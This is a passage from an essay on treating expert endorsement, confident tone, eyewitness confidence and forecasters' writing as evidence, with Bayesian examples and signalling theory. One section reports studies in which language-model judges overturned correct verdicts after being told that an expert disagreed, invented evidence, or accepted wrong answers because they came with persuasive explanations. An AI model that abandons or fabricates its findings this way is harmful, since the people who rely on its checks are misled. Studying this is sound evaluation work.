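| 70% | 70% | 87.5% | 56% |
| 90% | 90% | 96% | 25% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The last column matters for any experiment in which a judge abandons her own verdict. The expert here is right 75% of the time. If a judge who is right 70% of the time thinks she has found a flaw and then learns that the expert approves, she should put the probability that the argument is sound at 56% and side with the expert. A judge who is right 90% of the time should stick to her own verdict. In this example, a judge should side with the expert only if she is less accurate than the expert.

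These figures also assume that the judge and the expert make mistakes independently. Suppose the expert still approves 25% of all unsound arguments, but 60% of those that fooled the judge, because the same flaws are hard for both to see. Among arguments that seem sound to the judge, the endorsement then has a likelihood ratio of only 75/60, or 1.25, and raises her confidence from 70% to 74% rather than 87.5%.

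Some philosophers think the expert's verdict screens off the layperson's reasons, rather than the reverse. Grundmann argues in *Preemptive Authority* that laypeople should not use their own reasons about a subject when they have expert testimony on it. The judge loses nothing by following this rule in the table's first row, where her impression is no better than a coin toss. If her impression were right 70% of the time, following it would leave her 75% sure of every endorsed argument, when she could have been 87.5% sure of some and 56% sure of others. Her yes-or-no verdicts would be the same, though, so the loss would matter only when she needs to be surer than 75% before acting.

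*Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert* objects to the idea that expert testimony screens off a person's other reasons. As the title suggests, one worry is that some experts exploit the people who trust them, and a person who has set aside all her own reasons will have trouble noticing the exploitation.

### Counting a cue twice

In the calculation above, the judge forms an impression of the argument and then multiplies by the ratio for the endorsement. This is correct only if the endorsement hasn't already affected the impression. Style makes that hard to guarantee, because nobody can read an argument separately from its wording.

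The confident tone in the first section has a likelihood ratio of 2. Suppose that ratio also holds among arguments whose content seems equally good, and that a judge would think a particular argument 70% likely to be sound if it were worded neutrally. Counting the tone once raises the odds from 7:3 to 14:3, or 82%. But suppose the confident wording also makes the reasoning itself seem tighter, so that she is already at 82% when she finishes reading. If she then doubles the odds again because the author sounds sure, she ends at 90%, as if the tone had a ratio of 4. She may not notice that she counted the tone twice, because she used it knowingly only once.

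The statistician Andrew Gelman discusses the same mistake in *When I said, "judge this post on its merits"*. A correspondent asked him whether it was un-Bayesian to tell readers to ignore his qualifications, since qualifications are prior information. Gelman replied that readers should judge the post on its merits and then combine that judgement with what they think of him. He adds that a Bayesian wants everybody else to be non-Bayesian. If a referee approves a paper partly because its author is famous, an editor who considers both the approval and the author's fame counts the fame twice.

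Covering the author's name until the end of the reading keeps the name from influencing how readers judge the argument, but hiding the prose style would require somebody to rewrite the argument. Whether institutions should hide sources altogether is a separate question.

Double counting can also arise when a person treats her own judgment as evidence. Weatherson considers someone who concludes from some evidence that a claim is true, then notices that a rational person, herself, has reached that conclusion. Her conclusion gives an outsider some evidence for the claim, but if she adds it to the evidence she based it on, she seems to count that evidence twice. She would avoid the problem if her conclusion replaced the evidence, but Weatherson argues that it doesn't.

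### Choosing between rival experts

A councillor who can't assess the engineering may hear two engineers disagree. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asks whether such a novice can ever be justified in trusting one expert over another while remaining a novice. The philosopher John Hardwig had earlier written that a layperson's reliance on experts is necessarily blind. Goldman thinks the novice has some evidence and lists five sources: the arguments the experts give, agreement from other experts, appraisals of the two (including their credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

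Goldman divides the statements in an expert's argument into *esoteric* ones, which the novice can't verify, and *exoteric* ones, which she can. The important premises are usually esoteric, and the novice usually can't judge how strongly they support the conclusion either. She can therefore rarely get what he calls direct justification, which comes from seeing that the premises are true and support the conclusion.

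A novice may get indirect justification from the way a debate between experts goes. Suppose one expert answers every piece of evidence that her rival offers, while the rival never answers hers. The novice can't tell whether the answers are correct, but Goldman thinks she may still take this "dialectical superiority" as a sign, though not a conclusive one, that the expert knows more, and infer that the expert's conclusion is more likely to be right. He gives less weight to how quickly and smoothly an expert responds. Speed may show that she has thought about the objection before, but skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can look better informed than they are.

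The inference has two steps, from performance to expertise and from expertise to truth, and each weakens the evidence. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the debate's winner is the better expert, and that the better expert is right 80% of the time when the two contradict each other. Then the winner is right with probability 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 62%.

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, thinks that winning a debate is not evidence of greater expertise in the disputes where novices most need help. In arguments over climate change, he writes, both genuine experts and industry shills can offer smooth rebuttals. Smoothness shows familiarity with the subject and rhetorical skill, and prepared debaters should outshine experts who are not skilled at debating. If so, the debate gives the novice no reason to prefer either side.

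Goldman is also wary of counting heads. If X and Y both believe a claim, the likelihood ratio for their agreement is the ratio for X's belief multiplied by

P(Y believes it | X believes it, and it is true) ÷ P(Y believes it | X believes it, and it is false)

Suppose Y follows X 80% of the time whether or not the claim is true. The likelihood ratio for Y's agreement, given X's, is then 0.8/0.8, or 1, so Y adds no evidence. Goldman calls such a Y a *non-discriminating reflector* of X. A guru's devoted followers are the extreme case. However many there are, they add nothing to the guru's word, even if each is as reliable as the guru. The formula also applies to an expert who shares the judge's blind spots, with the judge's own impression in place of X.

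Levy replies that a novice can't tell how independent the experts are. Scientists constantly depend on one another, and knowing how much dependence is healthy takes expertise in their field. In his view, people can use Goldman's criteria to extend trust from sources they already trust to new ones, but the criteria can't help someone who started out trusting the wrong people.

An expert's interests are often easier to find out. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of the studies funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. The gap doesn't prove distortion, because companies could have got this result honestly by funding only studies of their most promising drugs. Still, a novice learns less from the lack of an unfavourable conclusion in a company-funded study, because such studies rarely reach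 one.

Goldman suggests that track records may be the best evidence, because esoteric statements, which only experts can assess, can become exoteric, so that novices can check them too. A layperson today can't say whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will know. A novice can see that someone has repeatedly been right about such things without learning how they do it. Goldman admits that track records are often unavailable. Jurors, for instance, can't look up the witnesses' past performance.

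### Models that can check for themselves

If a judge can check a claim thoroughly, an expert's opinion of it should have little effect on her judgment. Two studies from 2026 tested this with language models that could examine the evidence themselves.

In an experiment by Brown and colleagues, four models that could run code, query databases and inspect files graded the work of other AI systems. The tasks came from five datasets, and automatic checks had established whether each piece of work had succeeded. Each model graded each piece of work three times, and the researchers took the majority verdict. They then added a sentence saying that a domain expert had confidently reached the opposite verdict, and had the model grade the work three more times. The added sentence reversed some correct verdicts for every model on every dataset, and up to 40% in the worst case.

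The note always contradicted the model, so the "expert" was wrong whenever the model had been right. Brown and colleagues also counted the cases where the model had been wrong, and found that across the five datasets the note led Claude Sonnet 4.6 to abandon 18% of its correct verdicts and 30% of its incorrect ones. This is roughly how an imperfect checker should behave, giving way more readily when her own evidence is weaker. At these rates, such a note does more harm than good if the model is right on more than about 62% of tasks.

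The strongest evidence of error comes from how the verdicts changed. A panel of three models, including Claude Opus 4.7, which was also one of the four judges, compared each reversed verdict with the original run. It attributed 67% to 75% of the harmful reversals by the two Claude models to "over-trust", meaning that the judge investigated much as before, reached the same conclusion and then overrode it to match the note. The two open-weight models more often stopped investigating early or invented evidence. These classifications were made by language models, although the researchers also compared them with human annotations.

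The two Claude models reversed more of their correct verdicts on runs where they had investigated longer. Brown and colleagues conclude that telling these models to look harder won't fix the problem. But the correlations are weak (0.21 and 0.23), and hard tasks probably both take longer and leave more room for doubt.

In a separate test, Sonnet 4.6 responded to the note's content much as a listener weighing testimony would. A note that named a reviewer but gave no verdict had about the same effect as neutral text of the same length. Verdicts attributed to a domain expert had the most influence and those attributed to another language model had the least, and "definitely" had more influence than "might". But the model didn't seem to screen off the source after checking the work, because the expert's opinion still kept much of its weight. An instruction not to defer to any stated verdict cut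 harmful reversals from 18% to 5%, but also cut helpful ones from 30% to 12%.

In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) varied the argument without attributing it to an expert. They gave 14 models that can read images a picture, a question about it and a proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was correct. The picture, question and answer stayed the same, but the answer came either alone or with a supporting explanation. A judge that can see the answer in the picture doesn't need the explanation.

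The main set had 96 wrong answers and 84 right ones. Without explanations, the models rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers on average. They rejected 29.7% when given an ordinary explanation and 28.6% when given the reasoning that had originally produced the answer. Explanations designed to be persuasive were no more effective than ordinary ones at getting wrong answers accepted. The models also rejected fewer right answers, 12.6% with an ordinary explanation compared with 23.3% without one. Because of this, the drop in overall accuracy, less than two percentage points from 58.3%, understates how much worse the models became at catching errors.

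Cai and colleagues used signal detection theory, which separates how well a judge tells right answers from wrong ones (*discriminability*) from how readily it accepts answers in general (the *criterion*). The explanations made the models more likely to accept answers but had no clear average effect on discriminability. Based on the average rates, a model's "reject" became stronger evidence that an answer was wrong (the likelihood ratio rose from about 1.8 to 2.4), and its "accept" became slightly weaker evidence that an answer was right (the ratio fell from 1.33 to 1.24).

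The content of the explanations mattered. Generic text that didn't address the question made the models slightly less willing to accept an answer, and an explanation taken from a different question made them much less willing. The models also used the pictures, since replacing them with blanks reduced discriminability in 40 of 44 combinations of model and condition.

On their own, these models answered only 52% of the questions in the main set correctly. As the 70% example showed, weak checkers have good reason to use other evidence, and outside the experiment a coherent explanation may well be a sign of a right answer. That reason is weaker for a second set of 70 easy questions, which the models answered correctly 93% of the time. When Cai and colleagues paired these questions with deliberately wrong answers, the models rejected 84% of the answers when they came without an explanation and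 77% when they came with a persuasive one. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered all the easy questions correctly, but its rejection rate still fell by about six points when the wrong answers came with persuasive explanations.

Not every model was susceptible. In the main set, Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 2 to 6 points more wrong answers when they came with explanations, and GPT-5.6 Luna 6 to 11 points more, depending on the kind of explanation, although Luna became more accepting in a later test with different pictures. Cai and colleagues also tried something close to Gelman's advice, telling ten models to answer the question themselves before judging the proposed answer. This raised the rejection rate for wrong answers by 13% relative to persuasive explanations alone. An instruction to decide conservatively raised it by 25%, but the effect ranged from a gain of almost 23 points for one model to a loss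 of one point for another.

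## How well confidence, expertise and careful writing track correctness among people

The likelihood ratios used so far, 2 for a confident tone and 3 for an expert's endorsement, are only illustrations. Estimating real ones requires claims that can be checked, such as answers to puzzles, identifications after staged crimes, and forecasts whose date has passed. On that evidence, the confidence a witness states at a first lineup is a strong cue to correctness, while the confidence of a forecaster's prose is a weak and inconsistent one.

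### The confidence heuristic

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, asked college students to compare two fictional financial advisers who had estimated how likely several stocks were to rise. The moderate adviser was reasonably well calibrated and the extreme one was overconfident. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the extreme adviser. Their ratings suggest they did so because they took the adviser's confidence as a sign of greater knowledge and, in the third experiment, of more correct predictions about whether a stock would rise or fall. Price and Stone call this a confidence heuristic.

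These experiments measure only how much people rely on cues such as confidence. The researchers invented both advisers, so the students' preference is not evidence about whether confident advisers generally know more. Assuming that they do misled the students in this case, although listeners trust a speaker less when feedback exposes the speaker's overconfidence.

Thomas and McFadyen had already proposed a game-theoretic account of a confidence heuristic. If people speak as confidently as their information warrants, and listeners side with whoever sounds more confident, a group can pool what its members know without anyone having to explain it. The theory applies only when people want the same outcome.

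Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018), in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, tested both halves of this proposal. In their first experiment, 56 students worked in pairs to pick a culprit from nine photographs. Each student had a police-style composite picture that the partner couldn't see. One picture closely resembled the culprit, and the other didn't strongly resemble anyone. The partners talked for up to two minutes, then each chose a face. Each earned 40p if both chose the culprit, 20p if they agreed on an innocent person, and nothing if they disagreed. In the second experiment, 82 students judged which of two shapes was closer in size to a third, and one partner in each pair had a much easier comparison than the other.

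| | Faces | Shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Right when working alone with good evidence (pilot study) | 73% | 91% |
| Right when working alone with poor evidence (pilot study) | 7% | 53% |
| Average confidence after talking, good evidence | 70 | 84 |
| Average confidence after talking, poor evidence | 57 | 68 |
| Trials on which the better-informed partner prevailed | 61% | 86% |
| Trials on which the worse-informed partner prevailed | 32% | 8% |

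Partners with good evidence were more confident and usually won the argument. In the face task, talking raised the share of badly informed students who chose the culprit from 7% to 60% and lowered it among the well informed from 73% to 66%. Across all students, the average rose from 40% to 63%. No personality measure, including assertiveness, predicted who persuaded whom.

The confidence figures were informative as comparisons but not as absolute levels. In the pilot study for the shapes, people with poor evidence were practically guessing but still reported confidence of 72% to 76%.

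The third experiment compared face-to-face talk with instant messaging and found similar effects, so the heuristic doesn't seem to depend on tone of voice or eye contact. Partners with good evidence typically suggested an answer first, and Pulford and colleagues think going first may itself be persuasive.

These results don't isolate the effect of tone, however, because the researchers never varied tone while holding the evidence constant. A student with a good likeness could also say more about it ("the ears are quite long"), so some of the persuasion may have come from the content, although the shapes gave students less to describe than the faces did.

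### Eyewitnesses

Psychologists have studied confidence most thoroughly in police lineups, where a witness looks for the culprit among one suspect and several "fillers", known innocents who resemble the suspect. Early studies found correlations of only 0 to .20 between a witness's confidence and accuracy, and some American courts began telling juries that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. Wixted and Wells (2017), in *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy*, argue that these correlations hid a strong relationship between the two.

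Part of the problem was that the early studies pooled witnesses who picked somebody with witnesses who picked nobody, whose confidence is much less informative. A 1995 meta-analysis found a correlation of .41 between confidence and accuracy among witnesses who picked somebody.

The correlation coefficient is also a misleading measure of how well confidence tracks accuracy. Suppose half of all witnesses say they are 70% sure, the other half say 80%, and both groups are right exactly as often as they say. Their calibration is perfect, but the correlation is only .12 because the two groups differ so little. If the groups said 10% and 90% instead, and were still perfectly calibrated, the correlation would be .80. In one study that Wixted and Wells discuss, witnesses with 0–20% confidence were right 27% of the time and those with 90–100% confidence were right 85% of the time, although the correlations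 were only .32 and .36.

Even the 85% is too low for a court's purposes, because it counts choosing a filler as an error. Fillers are not prosecuted, so a jury needs to know how often a *suspect* whom a witness confidently identifies is guilty.

Wixted and Mickes (2025), in *Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field*, report the counts needed to work this out, from an online experiment by Ayala and colleagues. The 6,230 participants watched a mock crime from a simulated distance of 10 to 210 feet, then saw a lineup that might not include the culprit. They stated their confidence immediately. The fourth column shows the rate of identifications of guilty suspects divided by the rate for innocent ones.

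| Stated confidence | Identified the guilty suspect (of 3,510 lineups) | Identified an innocent suspect (of 2,720 lineups) | Ratio for identification and confidence together | Ratio for confidence alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90–100 | 933 | 23 | 31 | 3.7 |
| 70–80 | 556 | 46 | 9.4 | 1.1 |
| 0–60 | 590 | 119 | 3.8 | 0.45 |

An identification is evidence of guilt however sure the witness is, with a ratio of 8.6 across all levels of confidence. The last column shows how much the witness's confidence changes the odds of guilt once we know that the witness identified the suspect. High confidence multiplies the odds by 3.7, which raises the ratio to about 31 (8.6 × 3.7), and low confidence more than halves them. The counts for innocent suspects are estimates, because the lineups without the culprit had no designated suspect, so Wixted and Mickes counted one sixth of the choices in those lineups.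 The figure of 31 is approximate because only 23 innocent suspects were counted at high confidence.

If half of all suspects are guilty, these ratios imply that a high-confidence identification is right about 97% of the time and a low-confidence one 79%. The share of guilty suspects may be lower in real lineups. In a field study with the Houston police, Wixted and Mickes estimate that only 35% of lineups contained the culprit, which would lower the figures to 94% and 67%. The 35% comes from a statistical model that assumes fair lineups, because nobody knows for certain which Houston suspects were guilty. Critics suspected that the lineups were biased against innocent suspects, but Wixted and Mickes got the same estimate when they refitted the model to allow for such bias.

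A witness's confidence stops being a useful sign of accuracy if the police wait too long to ask about it. In American DNA exonerations involving a mistaken identification, the witnesses were highly confident at trial, but Wixted and Wells report that most had been unsure at first. Jennifer Thompson hesitated for nearly five minutes over a photo lineup before saying of Ronald Cotton, "I think this is the guy." Feedback from the police made her surer, and in 1985 she confidently identified him in court as the man who had raped her. Cotton spent more than ten years in prison before a DNA test cleared him.

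We can't calculate a likelihood ratio for courtroom confidence from exonerations alone, because they include only witnesses who were wrong. But encouragement from the police, or news that another witness chose the same person, raises confidence without making the original identification more accurate. If all witnesses have become certain by the time they testify, their certainty has a likelihood ratio of 1.

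Bad procedures also make confidence a weaker cue to accuracy. In a *showup*, the police present the witness with a single suspect, often near the scene. *Predicting accuracy in eyewitness showups* (Mickes, Amendola and colleagues, 2026) found that confidence still indicated accuracy in live showups, but it also describes an earlier experiment in which the suspect stood beside a police officer and held his hands as if handcuffed. Half of the false identifications in that experiment were made with high confidence, compared with about 12% in the lineups in the table. The ratio for confidence alone could therefore have been at most 2 (1 ÷ 0.5), even if every correct witness had been highly confident.

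Researchers disagree about whether confident identifications are reliable when the witness had a poor view. In Ayala's experiment, a third of the participants made a high-confidence identification after viewing the crime from 10 feet. Fewer than 3% did so from 210 feet, but those identifications were still right 89% of the time. People seem to notice when their memory is poor and make fewer confident identifications. In another experiment, however, high-confidence identifications from 20 metres were right only 63% of the time, though there were just 19 of them. *Using live-action 360-degree video to assess the impact of exposure duration* describes the findings since 2017 as mixed.

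### Expertise

Mizrahi's argument that expert opinion is weak evidence relies on studies of how often experts' forecasts come true. The usual reply is that forecasting is an unfair test because expertise needs feedback. A meteorologist learns the next day whether it rained and can adjust her methods, while a specialist who predicts a revolution may wait decades to find out. On this view, the ratio should be high for the meteorologist and near 1 for the specialist.

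The evidence on political forecasting is more mixed than either side suggests. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski et al., 2024) examined judgements that people made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting nuclear proliferation but not on a second topic. Neither topic offers quick feedback, so differences in feedback don't obviously explain why specialised knowledge helped with only one.

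The confidence that professional intelligence analysts express has tracked correctness well. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* covers 3,622 forecasts from strategic intelligence reports, of which 2,013 used words such as "likely" that the researchers could translate into probabilities. These forecasts were very well calibrated and distinguished well between events that happened and events that didn't. If anything, the analysts were underconfident, and the researchers found no evidence that easy questions explained the results. Readers of such reports have good reason to take the analysts' hedges literally.

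A low accuracy score also doesn't show that an expert's opinion is weak evidence. Suppose that borders change in 5% of the cases experts consider, and that an expert predicts a change in 40% of the cases where one occurs and in 4% of the cases where none does. She is right 93% of the time, while someone who always says "no change" is right 95% of the time. But his forecasts have a likelihood ratio of 1, because he would say the same thing whatever was going to happen. Her prediction of a change has a likelihood ratio of 40/4, or 10, and raises the probability of a change from 5% to 34%. An overall accuracy rate therefore can't settle Mizrahi's claim.

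Goldman thought that track records might be a novice's best evidence about experts, and forecasting tournaments support this view. The Good Judgment Project, which competed in a tournament run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, named its best 60 forecasters "superforecasters" after the first year. *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales* (Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues, 2022) reports second-year scores in standard deviations from each question's average. Superforecasters scored 0.45 above average, other forecasters who were also trained and worked in teams scored 0.17 above, and untrained people working alone scored 0.17 below. The project put the superforecasters in teams with one another, so some of their advantage probably came from their teammates.

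### What the writing reveals

Forecasters in these tournaments often explain their forecasts in writing, so researchers can compare the prose of good and bad forecasters. In *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text*, Zong, Ritter and Hovy (2020) collected 55,099 forecasts with written reasons from 2,284 users of Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting website. They ranked the users by accuracy, adjusted for question difficulty, and compared the best 500 with the worst 500.

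The best forecasters wrote more, averaging 69 tokens (words and punctuation marks) against 47. They used more numbers, quoted outside sources more often, wrote more about the past and used less emotional language. They also hedged more, with a larger share of uncertain statements and more words such as "maybe" and "perhaps". Their prose was harder to read, so readers who take ease of reading as a sign of quality will be misled here.

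A computer model that saw only the text could tell members of the two groups apart about 70% of the time. Zong and colleagues also tried to identify good forecasters from the first explanation each person wrote. Of the 100 people their best model for this task ranked highest, 67 were in the better half. Ranking people by the accuracy of their first forecast identified 62, and was possible only once the outcome was known.

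Karvetski and colleagues looked for particular habits of reasoning. One is using a *comparison class*, which means asking how often similar things have happened. When forecasters were asked whether North Korea would launch a medium-range missile in the summer of 2019, one wrote about Kim Jong Un's need for attention, while another used a comparison class, noting that the last known launch of this kind was in 2017. Another habit is *dialectical complexity*, which means weighing considerations that point in different directions ("however") rather than piling up reasons on one side ("moreover").

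The first data set contained 27,507 explanations by 485 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for paid online tasks, and the second contained 69,263 forecasts from four years of the Good Judgment Project. The correlation between accuracy and the use of comparison classes was .18 in the first set and .32 in the second. For dialectical complexity, the correlations were .20 and .28. Both features predicted accuracy better than the length of the explanation did. For tentative words, the correlation was .17 in the first set and .03 in the second, where it was not statistically significant.

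In the project's fourth year, forecasters could tick a box to say they had used a comparison class. Ticking the box correlated much more weakly with accuracy (.15) than did comparison classes that the software detected in the text (.33).

Length is a particularly unreliable cue to accuracy. Some forecasters knew that the organisers would judge them on how well their explanations followed the training guidelines, not on accuracy. This way of judging them added about 21 words to their explanations but raised their accuracy by only 0.04 standard deviations. Working in a team added about 9 words and raised accuracy by 0.18 standard deviations.

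### Does a confident tone help at all?

Tentative wording was associated with greater accuracy on Good Judgment Open, but only very weakly in the Good Judgment Project. Zong and colleagues also analysed notes in which 19 financial analysts predicted companies' earnings, and compared each analyst's forecasts with that analyst's own average. In these notes, the more accurate forecasts contained fewer uncertain statements.

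Zong and colleagues suggest that skilled people hedge more overall, but that any given person is more likely to be right when they hedge less. These two effects can cancel out. For example, two forecasters might make 100 claims each. The skilled one hedges 80 claims and gets 60 of those right, along with 18 of the 20 she doesn't hedge. The unskilled one hedges 20 and gets 10 of those right, along with 52 of the 80 he doesn't hedge. Each is 15 percentage points more accurate when not hedging, but a reader who can't tell the two forecasters apart will find that 70% of both the hedged and the unhedged claims are right. For that reader, a confident tone has a likelihood ratio of 1. For a reader who knows the skilled forecaster's habits, her confident tone has a likelihood ratio of about 2.5.

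This hypothesis fits the data but hasn't been tested much. Zong and colleagues found that analysts who hedged more tended to make smaller errors on average (a correlation of −.24), but with 19 analysts, that could easily be chance.

Confidence works well for eyewitnesses, who are also strangers to the people judging them. One difference from forecasters is that the witnesses said directly how sure they were. Forecasters express this as a probability, and the tone of the accompanying explanation is separate. A forecaster who writes "perhaps" beside an estimate of 5% is very sure that the event won't happen. The accuracy scores also reward suitable caution, since a forecaster who says 60% and is wrong loses less than one who says 95% and is wrong.

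### The cues as likelihood ratios

Most results for written explanations are correlations, which we can roughly convert to likelihood ratios. If a feature and accuracy are jointly normal with correlation r, the share of people in the upper half on one who are also in the upper half on the other is ½ + arcsin(r)/π. For the use of comparison classes, r = .32, so the share is 60%. Being in the upper half on that feature is therefore evidence of being in the more accurate half, with a likelihood ratio of 60/40, or 1.5.

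| Cue | Evidence that | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| High confidence at the first lineup, given an identification | the suspect is guilty | 3.7 |
| Low confidence at the first lineup, given an identification | the suspect is guilty | 0.45 |
| An explanation of 100 or more tokens | the writer is among the best 500 forecasters, not the worst 500 | 2.2 |
| The text model ranks a first explanation in its top 100 | the writer is in the better half | 2.0 |
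| Above-average use of comparison classes | the writer is in the better half | 1.3–1.5 |
| Above-average dialectical complexity | the writer is in the better half | 1.3–1.4 |
| Above-average use of tentative words | the writer is in the better half | 1.0–1.2 |

The last row implies that a confident tone, meaning few tentative words, has a ratio between 0.8 and 1. Among forecasters, signs of care are a better cue to correctness than sounding sure, which is at best neutral. The expert studies don't report the rates needed to add a row for experts.

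Even the better text cues are weak, since a likelihood ratio of 1.5 raises a reader's probability only from 50% to 60%. That ratio also describes a forecaster's average over many explanations. A single explanation is a noisier sample, so its ratio should be closer to 1. The ratio of 2.2 for length also overstates how useful length is, because it leaves out everyone in the middle of the ranking. Multiplying the ratios would count the same evidence repeatedly, because longer explanations also score higher on comparison classes and complexity, with correlations above .70. All of these forecasters wrote before language models could supply base rates and balanced paragraphs on request.

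## What keeps a signal informative, and how imitation destroys it

A forecaster can write "however" and quote a base rate without having thought any harder, and a witness can claim to be certain when she is guessing. Some cues still correlate with correctness among people, so something must discourage imitation. The drawbacks of imitation may outweigh its benefits, the speaker may have nothing to gain from misleading the listener, or the listener may punish speakers she catches misleading her.

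### Cost

The economist Michael Spence gave the classic account of costly signals in 1973, using education as his example. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) applies his reasoning to written job applications. Suppose a worker who understands a job needs five minutes to write a proposal that fits it, and a worker who doesn't understand it needs an hour. Both value their time at $24 an hour, and a fitting proposal raises a worker's expected earnings by $10. The proposal costs the first worker $2 and the second $24, so only the first writes one. An employer can then infer from the proposal that its author understands the job, even if nothing in it would help anyone do the work.

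The signal depends on the two workers needing different amounts of time to write a fitting proposal. If both needed an hour, neither would write one, and if both needed five minutes, both would. A tool that writes the proposal in seconds for either of them therefore removes the information, even though the proposals look as good as before.

A confident tone takes almost no extra effort, since "definitely" is as easy to type as "perhaps". If it is informative, something other than effort must be keeping it so.

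### Shared interests

Economists call a message *cheap talk* if it costs nothing to send and the listener can't verify it. Cheap talk works well between people who want the same outcome, like the students in the last section who earned money only if they agreed on a culprit. In 1982 Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much information cheap talk can convey when the speaker's and listener's interests differ somewhat.

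Suppose a mechanic inspects a customer's brakes, whose wear is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 (new) to 1 (worn out). The customer wants an accurate estimate, and the mechanic wants her to think the wear is 0.1 worse than it is. If she believed exact figures, he would add 0.1 to each, so she can't take them at face value. But she can trust two vague words, "fine" for wear below 0.3 and "worn" for wear above it. On hearing "fine" she estimates 0.15, the middle of that range, and on hearing "worn" she estimates 0.65. When the wear is exactly 0.3, he wants her to believe 0.4, which is 0.25 from both estimates. Below 0.3, "fine" brings her closer to what he wants her to believe, and above 0.3 "worn" does, so he never gains by using the wrong word.

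The cut-off between the words is 0.5 minus twice the mechanic's bias. At a bias of 0.25 the cut-off is zero, so he says "worn" whatever he finds, and the word has a likelihood ratio of 1. If he had no bias, the customer could believe his exact figures.

### Penalties for being caught

A speaker who does want to mislead may still hold back because a confident mistake damages her reputation. Suppose that sounding sure gains her g, that the listener checks her claim with probability c, and that being caught in a confident mistake costs her L more than being caught in a hedged one. If she is right with probability p, it pays to sound sure when

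g > c × (1 − p) × L

Suppose a speaker gains g = 1 by sounding sure and loses L = 10 if she is caught being wrong. If the listener checks half of her claims (c = 0.5), she benefits from sounding sure only when she is more than 80% likely to be right, so her confidence is informative. If the listener checks only one claim in ten, she benefits whenever she has any chance of being right, so her confidence is uninformative.

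People do impose such penalties. In the two experiments of *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), an error damaged a witness's credibility more if she had been confident about it, and a less confident witness could then seem more credible than a more confident one. In *The benefits of knowing what you know (and what you don't)*, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney (2008) had participants choose between two opposing witnesses to a car accident. Credibility depended on calibration, meaning whether a witness had been confident when she was right and hesitant when she was wrong, rather than on confidence or accuracy alone. MacCoun and colleagues think people assume confidence is a valid cue until they learn something about the particular speaker.

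Bayes' rule leads to much the same conclusion. Suppose a judge hears two confident statements from a witness. The judge thinks there is an 80% chance that the witness is careful, in which case 95% of her confident statements are true, and a 20% chance that the witness is a bluffer, in which case half of them are. The judge should give each statement an 86% chance of being true. If the first turns out to be false, the odds that the witness is careful fall from 4 to 1 to 0.4 to 1, and the second statement's chance of being true drops to 63%. A hedged statement that turned out to be false would have lowered the judge's trust much less, because careful people hedge claims they are unsure of.

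### When checking is difficult

Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, tested what happens to the penalty when listeners can't easily check. Participants, mostly students, estimated strangers' weights from head-and-shoulders photographs. They could then revise their estimates after receiving advice from a fictional adviser who had supposedly seen the whole body. The confident adviser claimed to be 95% sure on average and the unsure one 30%. Accurate estimates earned tickets for a $100 prize.

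In the first experiment, 184 participants learned the true weight after each of the first five photographs. They rated the confident adviser slightly more credible than the unsure one when both had got these five right (4.0 against 3.7 out of 5), but less credible when both had got them wrong (2.2 against 2.8). How participants used the advice depended on the adviser's accuracy, and the adviser's confidence made no significant difference.

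In the second experiment, 377 participants got free feedback on the adviser's accuracy, no feedback, or the option to buy feedback for one ticket per photograph. They could earn at most two tickets per photograph. The table shows the average change in their estimates after the advice, as a share of the distance between their first estimate and the adviser's.

| Feedback on the adviser | Confident adviser | Unsure adviser |
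|---|---|---|
| Free | 72% | 63% |
| None | 93% | 60% |
| One ticket per photograph | 77% | 54% |

The first row's difference is not statistically significant, but the other two differences are. Without feedback, whether the adviser was right had no effect, since participants had no way of finding out.

Sah and colleagues made confidence worthless as a cue by giving confident and unsure advisers the same record, but relying on it was not clearly a mistake, as with the invented experts in the first section. Participants were more cautious in rating advisers than in following their advice. They gave a confident and accurate adviser a credibility rating of 3.5 without feedback and 4.4 with it, but followed the advice about equally in both cases.

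The results for paid feedback are more worrying. Participants with an unsure adviser bought feedback for 32% of the photographs, and those with a confident adviser for only 13%. Sounding sure thus lowers the chance of a check, and with it the expected penalty that is supposed to discourage unwarranted confidence. With g = 1 and L = 10 as before, a speaker who faced a 32% chance of a check would gain by sounding sure only if she were at least 69% likely to be right. At a 13% chance, that threshold falls to 23%. Confidence swayed the participants who bought no feedback. They moved 83% of the way to a confident adviser's estimate and 42% of the way to an unsure one's, while buyers moved about 67% in both cases. However, participants chose whether to buy feedback, so the feedback may not have caused this difference.

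Without feedback, people can still partly judge an adviser by whether the adviser agrees with them when they are sure of their own opinion. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2020) reports that people can use this method to learn how accurate and how well calibrated an adviser is, provided the adviser's errors are independent of theirs. But errors are often correlated, and an adviser who shares a person's mistakes will seem more reliable to that person than they are.

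Competition makes bluffing more tempting. Radzevick and Moore (2011), in *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, ran experiments in which advisers sold advice either in competition with other sellers or to a customer paired with them. The advisers were overconfident in both settings, and overconfidence helped them sell, but those with competitors were more overconfident. In the formula, competition raises g, because a hedging adviser loses the customer to a rival. With half of all claims checked, doubling g to 2 lowers the point at which sounding sure is worthwhile from 80% to 60%.

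### The arithmetic of imitation

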